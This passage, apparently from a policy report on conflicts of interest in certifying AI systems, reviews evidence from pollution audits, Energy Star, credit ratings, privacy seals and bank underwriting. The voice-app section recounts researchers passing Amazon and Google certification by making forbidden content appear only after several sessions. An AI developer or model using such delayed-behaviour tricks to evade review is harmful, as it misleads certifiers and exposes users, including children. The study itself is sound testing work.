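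The treatment plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations below the control group's. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary.) Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The estimate depends on a few very dirty control plants, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

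Plants had a strong reason to respond to honest audits because the regulator had cut off the utilities of about one in ten of them in the year before the study. More honest AI certification would achieve much less if regulators and buyers did nothing when a supplier failed to get certified.

### What the Gujarat result leaves open

Every plant in the treatment group received all the safeguards together, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of any one of them. The sample was too small to test them separately, and some probably wouldn't work alone. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would help auditors win business even with back-checks. If auditors were randomly assigned but not checked, a plant could pay its auditor on the side. And an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling has a reason to skip it, regardless of who pays the fee.

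Two comparisons suggest that checking and rewarding accuracy helped, on top of the change in who paid. Reported pollution at plants in the treatment group rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. Auditors who had recently had a back-check also became more accurate at control plants, presumably because they realised that the colleges might check their work there too. But the researchers did not randomise either comparison, so something else could have caused the differences.

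The experiment tested only the fee conflict and did not vary whether an auditor owned a plant, used its products or competed with it. In the earlier model, the reform removes the fee at stake (F) and makes exposure more likely (p), but a certifier such as Mauritius Telecom would still face the cost of replacing its own system (S).

Back-checks are the part most likely to work for a dual-role certifier, because they can catch a false pass whatever its motive. They can be infrequent. If a checker repeats one result in five at random, a certifier that falsifies ten results has about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of escaping every check.

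The checker has to measure the same thing as the certifier. In Gujarat the colleges could sample the same boiler stack ten days later, but an AI supplier may have updated its model by then. An AI certifier would therefore need to keep a copy of the version it tested. The colleges held licences to audit a different class of plant, so they weren't competing with the auditors they checked. A neutral checker for AI in telephone networks may be harder to find, since the people who know most about it tend to work for operators and their suppliers.

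### Disclosing the conflict

Disclosure is a less demanding remedy, and both CHAI and Brundage and colleagues turned to it. The idea is that buyers who know about a conflict of interest can allow for it.

In laboratory experiments reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that people generally did not discount biased advice as much as they should, even when the adviser had disclosed the conflict of interest. Disclosure could also make the advice more biased. Advisers felt "morally licensed" to exaggerate once they had disclosed the conflict, and they also had a strategic reason to exaggerate, to offset the discount they expected.

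Together, the two effects can leave people worse off than if they had known nothing. Suppose an adviser would normally overstate a product's value by 10, and people who suspect nothing take off 2, leaving an error of 8. After disclosure, they take off 6, but the adviser now overstates the value by 16, so the error grows to 10. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, examined moral licensing and strategic exaggeration in two studies as explanations for why advisers become more biased after disclosing a conflict. A third study again found that disclosure could backfire. Other experiments have found that people who learn of a conflict trust the advice less but feel more pressure to follow it, because refusing can look like an accusation of corruption.

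Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reviewed laboratory experiments and found mixed results. In some, feedback, sanctions and social norms reduced the harm from disclosure. Cain and Banker were unconvinced, arguing that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear the adviser is lying on purpose. Their objection is reasonable, but Cain also co-wrote the two earlier papers, so the review is not an independent assessment of them.

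These results apply only loosely to certifiers. A body that tests software against fixed criteria has less room to exaggerate than a person giving advice, although a maturity score or a choice of benchmark gives it some. It is also unclear whether disclosing a conflict makes a committee feel morally licensed to exaggerate, as it can an individual. Large buyers see many certificates and could learn how much to discount them, but only if they can trace failures to the certifier. The experiments are still evidence that disclosure is a poor substitute for removing a conflict, though none of them tested a conflict in which the assessor competes with the party it assesses.

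### Twenty fake products for Energy Star

Energy Star is the US government's label for energy-efficient products. In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Energy ran it together. It covered more than 40,000 models, and for most product types manufacturers certified their own figures.

*Energy Star Program* (2010) describes a covert test by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. GAO investigators set up four fake manufacturers with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks. The investigators then submitted 20 fictitious products with figures that met the label's requirements. Energy Star approved 15, rejected two, and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended.

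Energy Star's rules required an independent third party to verify the claims for four of the 20 products, and the results for those four were very different.

| Independent verification required | Submitted | Approved | Rejected | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 16 | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Yes | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The one approval in the second row was for a room air cleaner, which appeared on the fake company's website as a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. The form had a field for a file number from Underwriters Laboratories, a testing organisation. The investigators left it blank, confirmed by email that the product met the safety standard, and got their approval without anyone checking with the laboratory. Energy Star rejected a ventilating fan after officials contacted the trade body that had supposedly tested it and learned that it had not tested the fan.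 A requirement for outside testing was therefore useful only if someone checked that the test had taken place.

Four products are too few for a reliable estimate of how much outside verification helps. The test does show that the other products received little review. Energy Star approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes and a refrigerator within a day. An official questioned a claim that a dehumidifier was 20% more efficient than the best one on the list, but accepted an email that repeated the figure.

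The most famous product approved was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. EPA officials said that probably nobody had read its description, because the software sent an application for review only if its figures looked unusual.

This looks much more like carelessness than bias. Neither agency sold appliances, and the companies that benefited were unknown. The EPA may have been mildly interested in having a long list of products, since Energy Star urged the fake monitor company to hurry so that its product could appear before the holiday season. But the main problem was that most applications got no real check. The label still had commercial value, and real firms tried to order from two of the fake companies.

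GAO did not test what happened after products reached the shops. Officials told GAO they relied partly on manufacturers, some of which tested their competitors' products and reported violations. After complaints from competitors, the Department of Energy reached an agreement with LG over how to test its refrigerators, and later ordered it to remove the label from some models, which led to a court dispute. Letting competitors report violations is better than letting them certify, because a rival has a strong motive to find faults but has to persuade someone else that they exist.

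Energy Star had started planning stricter checks before GAO published its results. Energy Star's *December 2nd General CB Training Presentation* compares the system used from 1992 to 2010 with the one that replaced it in 2011. Under the new system, manufacturers had to have products tested in EPA-recognised laboratories, and certification bodies reviewed the results before a product could carry the label. This would have stopped the petrol alarm clock, because the laboratory would have needed an actual clock to test.

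Manufacturers could still do some testing under the new system. According to Energy Star's *CB Training Presentation* (2016), a manufacturer's own laboratory could test without accreditation if it was in a certification body's supervision programme. GAO reported in 2011 that some manufacturers were considering reducing their participation because of the cost of third-party certification.

The reform reduced carelessness, but because manufacturers bear that cost, it also created a possible conflict of interest over fees. Retesting partly offsets this conflict. Certification bodies must have some products retested in outside laboratories. Energy Star lets the EPA nominate up to half of these products, and the rest are chosen at random. This resembles the back-checks in Gujarat, except that the certification bodies organise the checks on products they may have approved themselves.

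### Rule-breaking voice apps

Amazon and Google resemble a dual-role AI certifier more than the EPA does. Both sell voice assistants and decide which outside developers' apps may run on them. They have some reason to be strict, because a harmful app could embarrass them, but also to be lenient, because a larger choice of apps makes their assistants more attractive.

Cheng, Wilson and colleagues, in *Dangerous Skills Got Certified*, tested how Amazon and Google certify apps between April 2019 and July 2020. They built simple apps that each broke one of 55 rules on content or privacy. Some gave "facts" that included hate speech or advertising, and others told stories to children while asking for personal information. The researchers removed the offending content once an app passed. Amazon eventually approved every app, while Google approved 39%.

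| Type of app | Amazon: submitted | Amazon: approved | Google: submitted | Google: approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 115 | 115 (100%) | 201 | 104 (52%) |
| For children | 119 | 119 (100%) | 180 | 44 (24%) |
| All | 234 | 234 (100%) | 381 | 148 (39%) |

Amazon's final approval rate of 100% makes its checks look slightly worse than they were, because it approved 82% of the apps on the first attempt and rejected the other 41. The researchers then changed the rejected apps so that the forbidden content appeared only after several sessions, for example from the sixth on. Amazon approved 38 of these on the second attempt and the other three later. The same change did not get the remaining 233 apps past Google.

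Amazon's checking appears to have been hurried. Its reviewers normally tried fewer than three spoken responses and relied heavily on a form in which developers stated whether their app collected personal data. The researchers' database showed that someone on the review side had typed full names into one children's app. Its developer had stated on the form that it collected no such information, but Amazon still certified it. Amazon also approved 20 apps that one account had submitted within ten minutes, even though each broke a different rule.

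Amazon's decisions were inconsistent too. It twice rejected an app containing hate speech, giving a different reason each time, and then approved it with the same content. A reviewer who wanted to help the developer would have had no reason to reject the app twice. Google also rejected and approved the same app on different occasions.

Google had a similar interest in filling its store but rejected most of the apps, so such a conflict doesn't make lax checking inevitable. It could still have influenced how much each company spent on checking. Amazon had 3,401 children's apps in July 2020 and Google had 114, which may mean that Amazon cared more about having many apps, or that strict checks keep a store small. Cheng and colleagues could not separate these explanations because they did not vary what the companies stood to gain from a particular app.

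A modified version of their test could show whether a platform favors its partners. Researchers could submit the same rule-breaking app under several names, some belonging to the platform's partners and others to its rivals. If 80% passed in both groups, the checks would be weak but even-handed. If 80% of the partners' apps passed and only 40% of the rivals' did, that would be strong evidence of bias. The test would need many submissions, since the same app can pass one day and fail the next, and real companies would have to agree to lend their names.

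Two weaknesses of voice-app certification apply directly to AI. A short test can miss behaviour that appears only in a long conversation, as the session trick showed. Developers could also change a voice app's code after approval without a new review, because it ran on their own servers. Many AI products also run on the supplier's servers, so a certificate for them needs either a fixed version or repeated tests.

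The researchers also tested apps that were already available. They checked 755 of Amazon's children's apps, choosing those with a privacy policy or a low rating, and found 31 that broke the rules. They tested all 114 of Google's and found one. The Amazon sample was not random, so its 4% rate doesn't apply to the whole store, but the violations show that real developers had also got past the checks. Amazon told the researchers it had since added further checks, and Google said it would keep improving its own.

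*Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) gives newer figures for an AI app store, but on a much narrower question. It examined GPTs, the custom versions of ChatGPT that outside developers can publish through OpenAI. OpenAI requires GPTs that use outside services to link to a privacy policy, but does not enforce any review of the policy's contents. The researchers could open a policy for 92 of 109 web domains (84%) behind those services. Nine of the other links were broken, including a placeholder address that a developer had never replaced, and five led only to a home page.

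OpenAI's store seems no better on this basic point than Amazon's was in 2020, when 37 of 461 privacy links for children's apps (8%) were broken or led to a page without a policy. The two studies counted different things, so the comparison is rough. The GPT figures come from products already on sale, not from a covert test, so we can't tell from them how many bad GPTs OpenAI turned away. A missing policy that a simple link checker would have caught is a sign of weak checking, and there is no reason to suspect favouritism.

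### Privacy seals that attracted the wrong sites

Amazon and Google did not depend on a fee from each app they approved, but TRUSTe depended on the websites that applied to it, which paid up to $7,999 a year for a privacy seal. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested whether sites with a seal were safer than sites without one.

Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software signed up at each site with a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed downloads on test computers to look for spyware. Edelman compared about half a million popular sites, 924 of which had a TRUSTe seal. By SiteAdvisor's measure, 94.6% of the sites with a seal were trustworthy, compared with 97.5% of those without one, so a site with the seal was about twice as likely to be untrustworthy.

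A seal should raise a buyer's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's counts, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites and about 0.38% of untrustworthy ones had the seal. A buyer who knew these figures would have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, meaning that the applicants a certifier should least want are the keenest to apply. A dubious site gains a lot from looking respectable, and TRUSTe tended to rely on applicants' assessments of themselves. The share of its members that were untrustworthy rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006, although Edelman had to assume that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them. (This last figure is lower than the 5.4% in the main comparison because it covers all members, not just those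 among the most popular sites.)

TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. SDAIA and TM Forum have published less than this about refusals, but a certifier can reject 12% of applicants and still approve a group that is worse than average. A better defence is that SiteAdvisor measured things TRUSTe's rules did not restrict, such as spam and adware, so a site could meet the rules and fail the test. Edelman argued that ordinary users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. He disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

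The fee conflict may have made TRUSTe lenient. It earned money by certifying a site and nothing by refusing one, and it had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. It concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything. But BBBOnLine, a rival certifier, charged similar fees, and only three of the 287 sites with its seal in Edelman's sample were untrustworthy. Edelman attributes this to closer examination of applicants. With so few untrustworthy sites, the difference from sites without a seal is not statistically significant, so this only weakly suggests that a paid certifier can do better.

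BBBOnLine's stricter programme had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applications. It stopped accepting new applicants after Edelman had drafted his paper. A strict voluntary certifier can evidently struggle to find customers even when its seal is worth more to buyers.

In November 2014 TRUSTe settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it promised between 2006 and January 2013, and that it had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its certification process. The FTC (2015) approved the final order the following March.

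PNRC's *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014) reports TRUSTe's reply that it had missed less than 10% of the reviews due, and that these involved clients with multi-year contracts, most of whom it had reviewed every other year. The case concerned reviews that never took place, and the FTC did not accuse TRUSTe of knowingly passing bad sites. It is therefore evidence of neglect, though TRUSTe profited from that neglect because clients had paid for the reviews.

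TRUSTe's penalty came to less than $200 for each missed review, which consumer groups called far too low to deter anyone. According to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC*, the FTC answered that the penalty reflected a significant portion of what TRUSTe had received for the reviews it failed to conduct. By that standard, a certifier that skips reviews loses at most roughly what it earned from them, and only if caught, so any further deterrent would have to come from damage to its reputation.

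### Safe Harbor

The Safe Harbor agreement allowed US companies to receive personal data from the European Union if they declared that they followed seven privacy principles. The US Department of Commerce kept the public list of members, but the companies certified themselves.

In *The US Safe Harbor*, a study for the consultancy Galexia, Connolly (2008) checked all 1,597 entries on the Safe Harbor list in October 2008. After he removed duplicates, irrelevant entries and lapsed memberships, 1,109 organisations remained. Only 348 (31%) met basic requirements, which mostly came from the one Safe Harbor principle, out of seven, that covers enforcement and settling disputes. He didn't test the other six.

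Some of his tests were debatable. He excluded 107 organisations because the arbitration service they had chosen was too expensive for consumers, and another 151 because people needed a password or had to contact the company to see its privacy policy. But 463 organisations had already failed on simpler grounds, because their privacy policy was unreachable, did not mention Safe Harbor, or gave no information about who would handle a dispute. Even counting only these failures, 42% of current members fell short.

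Some companies also falsely claimed to be members of Safe Harbor. Connolly found 206 of them, and more than half of the claims were over a year out of date. Third-party certification did not reliably catch these claims, since 36 of the companies had a seal from a private scheme, such as TRUSTe's, confirming their membership. TRUSTe could have found the error by checking the public list.

Twenty-four companies also presented their own declarations as official approval, claiming that the Department of Commerce or the EU had certified them. The department had added to the confusion by issuing a "certification mark" for members to display. Only 13 of the 26 organisations using it met Connolly's requirements. An AI supplier could just as easily present a self-assessment or a public registry listing as government approval.

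The Department of Commerce didn't sell the services on its list, so Safe Harbor is mainly evidence of what happens when nobody checks. But the department had a reason to present the scheme as a success, and it advertised nearly 1,700 members when the true number was about a third lower. Connolly saw no sign that US authorities had acted against the false claims. Enforcement increased somewhat after his report, but five years later Galexia (2013) found that the overall level of false claims and non-compliance was still high.

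## Statistical studies of credit ratings and bank underwriting

Credit ratings are better suited than covert tests to revealing favouritism, because two or three agencies often rate the same bond but have different interests in it. If one agency gives higher ratings than its rival only to companies in which it has a stake, the quality of the bonds is unlikely to explain the difference.

A credit rating is an agency's opinion, on a fixed scale, of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. S&P's scale runs from AAA down to D, for default, and each step is called a notch. Bonds rated BBB- or higher count as investment grade, and many pension funds are not allowed to hold anything lower. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) describes the issuer-pays model, in which the borrower pays the agency and investors use the rating for free. Investors want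 accurate ratings, but the borrower wants a high one because it reduces the interest on the debt.

### S&P's switch to charging issuers

Investors used to pay for ratings. Moody's began charging issuers instead in 1970 and S&P followed in July 1974, so for four years issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P for ratings of the same bonds. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the gap disappeared. The comparison with Moody's rules out most explanations based on events, such as a recession, that should have affected both agencies' ratings.

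S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. The rise lowered interest rates by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, saving $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating, which is hard to explain without the conflict of interest created by the fees.

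The main weakness is that this was one switch by one agency, half a century ago. The comparison also can't show which agency had been right, and S&P's earlier ratings may have been too low. Investors who pay for ratings have interests of their own. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises research in which participants' ratings leaned towards their investor clients' positions, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. Having buyers rather than suppliers pay an AI certifier might therefore change the direction of its bias without removing it.

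### Structured debt

The fee conflict could influence ratings much more in structured debt. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a pool of loans or bonds that a bank divides into slices, called tranches. The top tranche gets paid first, so it can earn an AAA rating even if many of the underlying loans are risky. The agency's main decision is how large the top tranche may be, and banks could run the agency's own software in advance to see the limit its model would give.

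In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2009), a draft of an article they published in 2012, Griffin and Tang compared the model's results with the ratings one large agency gave, using data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. On average, the AAA tranche took up 12.1 percentage points more of the deal than it would have under the model, and 84% of the agency's adjustments were upward.

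The agency made the largest upward adjustments to the deals that did worst in its model. In the bottom fifth, the model supported an AAA rating for 42.6% of the deal, and the agency allowed 69.4%. In the top fifth, where the model's figure was already about 85%, the agency added almost nothing. Deals with larger adjustments suffered more downgrades later, which is not what one would expect if analysts had good reasons to overrule the model. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed its model and its own default standards, the average AAA tranche would have been rated BBB.

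This comparison doesn't vary the agency's interest, so on its own it could be evidence of bad judgement. Two related studies make that explanation less likely. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that agencies made upward adjustments when a rival's assessment was more lenient. Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, found that the department that rated new deals made more favourable assumptions than the department of the same agency that monitored them afterwards. The deals that the rating department treated most favourably were more likely to be downgraded.

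In the second result, internal separation was useful because the monitoring department had a different financial incentive and produced more realistic assumptions. But the new-deals department still issued the ratings. Similarly, if a telecoms operator's engineers know which AI systems fail in its network, a separate certifying unit will benefit from that knowledge only if the rules oblige the unit to use it.

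Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, tested whether an agency's best customers got better ratings. They used 1,404 pairs of deals and agencies from 1999 to 2011, and measured how much structured-debt business each issuer brought to Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Because issuers spread their business unevenly, Efing and Hau could compare how different agencies treated the same issuer. They converted each deal's ratings into the extra interest investors would normally demand, so better ratings meant a lower figure. The figure was 41% lower when an issuer brought an agency one standard deviation more business. For an average deal, that was a difference of only 0.04 percentage points, but the deals were very large.

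The effect was larger for complicated deals and during the boom of 2004 to 2006, as Bolton and colleagues' model would predict. A simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. The tranches below the AAA tranche absorb losses first, so the smaller they are, the more generous the AAA rating.

| Agency | Cushion below AAA, all deals | Cushion, top 10% of clients | Loans in arrears, all deals | Loans in arrears, top 10% of clients |
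|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | 33.1% | 26.1% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| S&P | 35.0% | 28.2% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Fitch | 24.2% | 19.9% | 1.6% | 1.9% |

All three agencies accepted thinner cushions against losses from their biggest clients, although those clients' loans were more often in arrears in the deals that had arrears data. The main weakness of this evidence is that generous ratings may have attracted the business, since an issuer that finds one agency generous will bring it more deals even if the agency never meant to reward anyone. Either way, the agency earns more by being generous. Most of the deals in the main analysis were European, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

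A long relationship seems to have a similar effect on ordinary corporate ratings. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that agencies' long-standing clients had better ratings than comparable companies but did not default less often. Some of them may simply have learned what an agency looks for.

The Progressive Policy Institute makes a reasonable case for the issuer-pays model. It argues that the model gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, and notes that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, higher-rated debt defaulted less often over ten years than lower-rated debt. Inflated ratings can still rank products correctly, which offers some reassurance to a buyer comparing two AI products by score, but not to one who relies on a pass mark.

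### More competition

A natural remedy for overly generous ratings is more competition among agencies. Becker and Milbourn tested this by tracking Fitch's growth into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but its growth varied by industry.

Where Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies' ratings rose and matched bond prices less closely. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one comparison, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade companies when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

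Fitch didn't choose its industries at random, and it may have done best where default was already hard to predict. Becker and Milbourn checked this and found that ordinary accounting figures predicted default as well in those industries as in others. But in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after allowing for unobserved differences between industries. The evidence that competition makes ratings worse is therefore much weaker than the evidence on fees.

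Competition may do more good where investors pay, as they mostly do for ratings of a company's environmental, social and governance (ESG) record. Chen, Dube and Froymovich, in *ESG Rating Competition and Rating Quality*, found that the established ESG raters disagreed less with one another after a new rater, Sustainalytics, entered in 2010. This doesn't show that the ratings became more accurate, but there was no sign that raters were competing to please the companies they rated.

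### What Moody's did for its shareholders

The studies of fees apply to any certifier that charges its applicants, but a certifier that also deploys AI is more like a rating agency whose owner lends to the companies the agency rates. US regulators addressed this conflict as early as 1984, when Security Pacific Bank proposed to buy Duff and Phelps, then the fourth-largest rating agency. The Federal Reserve ruled that Duff and Phelps could not issue public ratings under the bank's ownership, because the bank would effectively be rating its own borrowers.

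A subtler version of the problem arose when Moody's became a listed company in October 2000. Its largest shareholder was Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company, with an average stake of 16.4% over the following decade. Davis Selected Advisors, a fund manager, held 6.9%. Both also owned shares in many companies whose bonds Moody's rated.

Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of 9,550 new bonds issued from 2001 to 2010. They classed 927 as related to Moody's because the issuer was an important holding of one of two long-term Moody's shareholders. After adjusting for the issuer's size, debts, profits and industry, they found that Moody's ratings, relative to S&P's, were 0.467 of a notch higher for related bonds than for other bonds. The gap came from Moody's higher ratings, since S&P was no stricter than usual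 with these companies.

Several details fit the ownership explanation:

- Moody's was more favourable to Berkshire's companies (0.59 of a notch) than to Davis's (0.45), in line with the size of their stakes in Moody's.
- The advantage was larger for companies in which the two shareholders had bigger stakes, or had held shares for longer.
- When both agencies made the same downgrade, Moody's was 71 days slower for related bonds. There was no such difference for upgrades.
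- Important Berkshire and Davis companies had no advantage before Moody's was listed.

The last comparison is the most convincing. If Buffett had a talent for picking companies that Moody's also admired, the advantage should have existed before Berkshire held shares in an independent Moody's. The researchers also checked whether Moody's had learned something useful through its shareholders. Its higher ratings of bonds linked to those shareholders were not associated with a lower expected risk of default, and its rating changes gave the market no extra information.

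Half a notch in a rating was worth about $400,000 a year in interest on an average bond. Moody's staff could have favored the companies that mattered to Berkshire and Davis without being ordered to, because both firms published their main holdings, which made those companies easy to identify.

The evidence is limited because nearly all of it depends on two shareholders of one agency, and because S&P is not a perfectly neutral benchmark. Kedia and colleagues found that S&P itself favoured companies in which Goldman Sachs had important holdings while Goldman was a large shareholder of S&P's parent company. The main result still held when they used Fitch as the benchmark.

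The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. *Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls*, a preprint, used a different method, comparing each company linked to Berkshire with a group of other companies whose combined ratings had followed the same path before Moody's was listed. After the listing, the Berkshire companies' advantage reached nearly two notches by 2005 and then gradually faded.

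McIntyre (2009) reported in *Buffett & Berkshire* that Moody's downgraded Berkshire, its own largest shareholder, in April 2009, by two notches from Aaa, its highest rating, to Aa2. This is a counterexample, but it is a single case that the whole market was watching. Other agencies had already put Berkshire on watch, so leniency would have been conspicuous. A half-notch favour to one of dozens of companies in a shareholder's portfolio is much harder to notice.

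### Sustainability ratings and sister firms

The study of Moody's is more persuasive because *The Determinants of ESG Ratings* (Tang, Yan and Yao, 2025) found the same pattern at KLD, an ESG rater owned by the listed company MSCI. The paper calls a company KLD's "sister firm" if it is a large holding of one of the rater's large shareholders.

KLD tended to give sister firms higher ratings. A company can become a sister firm without doing anything, when an investor that already owns its shares also buys a large stake in the rater. After this happened, KLD raised its rating of the company, while other raters left theirs unchanged. Sister firms whose ratings started high also later had a poorer ESG record.

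Tang and colleagues found some evidence for an innocent explanation, that common owners helped companies learn what KLD looked for, but this help mainly affected information of little importance. They found little evidence that the owners had pushed companies to improve. They don't claim to have settled which mechanism was at work, and their data cover one rater over a fairly short period.

A sister company's commercial interests can have the same effect as a shareholder's. Moody's and S&P each bought ESG raters whose customers were mostly investors rather than the companies they rated. Kellogg School of Management (2024) summarises research by Li, Lou and Zhang, who examined more than 25,000 ESG ratings from before and after these purchases. Companies that already paid the new parent for credit ratings saw their ESG ratings rise by about 17% of a standard deviation relative to those from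 other raters. Accenture's role in the planned TM Forum certificate raises a similar concern, because a lenient assessment could help it keep a consulting client even if it earned nothing from the assessment.

These ownership studies are the closest statistical evidence on a state that owns both a certifier and the companies it certifies. As with Moody's and KLD, someone with power over the certifier also gains when the applicant does well. The Saudi crown prince chairs both SDAIA's board and the wealth fund that controlled SCAI and Elm, so the two companies were close to being SDAIA's sister firms, in Tang and colleagues' terms.

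A state could have much more influence over its certifier than Berkshire had over Moody's. Berkshire never owned more than about a fifth of Moody's, while a government can appoint its certifier's management and set its budget. If the bias grows with the owner's influence, as both studies suggest, it could be larger in a state scheme. But it may not be, because a government, unlike a fund manager, also has to consider voters and public safety. A bias of half a notch would change a pass-or-fail certificate only for products near the pass mark, but it would matter more in a graded scheme such as SDAIA's.

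A researcher could copy these designs for AI if two certifiers assessed the same products. The researcher would test whether the state's certifier was more generous than the outside one to state-owned companies in particular. If the state bought or sold a company, an even better test would be whether the company's grade changed with its owner.

### Banks that sold their borrowers' bonds

The best evidence on the other side comes from American banks before 1933. A commercial bank could lend to a company and also underwrite its bonds, which meant selling them to the public with the bank's reputation behind them. A bank that learned a borrower was in trouble therefore had an incentive to help the company issue bonds, have its own loan repaid from the proceeds, and leave the public with the losses.

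Congress thought this had happened and separated the two businesses in four sections of the Banking Act of 1933, together known as the Glass–Steagall Act (Congressional Research Service, *The Glass-Steagall Act*). The separation gradually eroded, and in 1999 Congress repealed the two sections that kept banks and securities firms from affiliating.

Kroszner and Rajan (1994), in *Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?*, tested the charge that commercial banks had fooled the public into buying bad securities. They compared how securities sold by commercial banks later performed against those sold by investment banks, which had no loans to protect. They found no evidence for the charge. Investors appear to have allowed for the conflict of interest, and this pushed the commercial banks towards underwriting safer companies.

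Manju Puri's research from 1994 and 1996 was even more favourable. Bonds underwritten by commercial banks were less likely to default, and investors paid higher prices for them. The price advantage was greatest for riskier securities that outsiders found hard to judge, where a lender's knowledge should help most. *Banks in Capital Markets* (Drucker and Puri, 2006) later surveyed the research on banks as underwriters.

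The pattern seen in the 1920s appeared again after 1987, when US banks were allowed to resume underwriting corporate securities through special subsidiaries. *Bank Underwriting of Debt Securities* found that when a bank underwrote bonds for a lower-rated company it had also lent to, investors paid more for them than for similar bonds underwritten by an investment house. It found no sign that the conflict of interest lowered prices, even when the company was raising money to repay the bank. However, the higher prices show only that investors trusted the banks, not that they were right to. The subsidiaries also operated behind regulatory barriers, so the results don't show what banks would do without such barriers.

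The main weakness of the historical studies is that banks chose which companies to underwrite. Researchers can compare bonds of similar size, type and rating, but a bank may still have selected the safer ones for reasons that do not appear in the records. The studies' averages can also hide cases in which buyers were badly cheated. Congressional hearings revealed that National City and Chase, two of the largest banks, had used misleading prospectuses in the 1920s.

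In the 1920s, some banks underwrote securities through an internal department and others through a separate affiliate. Kroszner and Rajan (1995), in *Organization Structure and Credibility*, found that the departments' securities appeared to be of better quality than the affiliates' but sold for lower prices. Investors evidently trusted a bank less when its lenders and underwriters worked more closely together. Banks therefore had a commercial reason to separate the two without being told to, and Kroszner and Rajan think regulators' interest in such barriers may be reasonable.

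This result is more encouraging for internal separation than the case of the rating agency's two departments. But the banks still owned the affiliates, and the higher prices mostly show that separation made them more credible. The prices are not evidence that separation made anyone more honest, because the departments had been selling good securities all along.

### Captive buyers and hidden failures

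The most appealing explanation of the banks' record is inside knowledge, and a similar argument is made for letting a deployer certify AI systems. A bank that has lent to a company knows its accounts, much as a telephone company knows how a supplier's AI behaves in its network. But this knowledge helps other buyers only if the certifier passes it on honestly. Researchers looked for signs that common ownership had made Moody's ratings better informed and found none. A deployer also has no inside knowledge of a rival's product that it has never used, which is where the competitor conflict arises.

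A stronger explanation is that investors can discount what a bank sells, which gives the bank a reason to behave well. If buyers suspect a bank is selling them its bad loans, they pay less, and the bank has to underwrite better companies or separate its lending from its underwriting to win them back. This works only if buyers can see the conflict, prices can adjust, and buyers have alternatives.

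Even bond investors don't always discount ratings that may be biased. Mählmann found that they demanded a discount from companies that had been with their rating agency for a long time. But in the study of Moody's, investors rewarded a higher rating just as much when the issuer was one of Berkshire's or Davis's companies. The connection was public, but to find it, buyers would have had to look through the agency's shareholders and then through those shareholders' portfolios. CDO investors also did not seem to notice that the department rating new deals used more generous assumptions, since interest rates did not reflect the difference.

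Most users of certified AI are in a weaker position than these investors. If the national operator helped write the criteria, a pupil in a Mauritian classroom who uses its tutor cannot demand a discount for that. A telephone customer will probably never see the certificate. If a government makes certification a condition of sale, even expert buyers need the certificate, whether or not they trust it. Kedia and colleagues cite a similar argument by the law professor Frank Partnoy, that Moody's and S&P stayed successful for so long because their ratings reduced the cost of complying with regulations.

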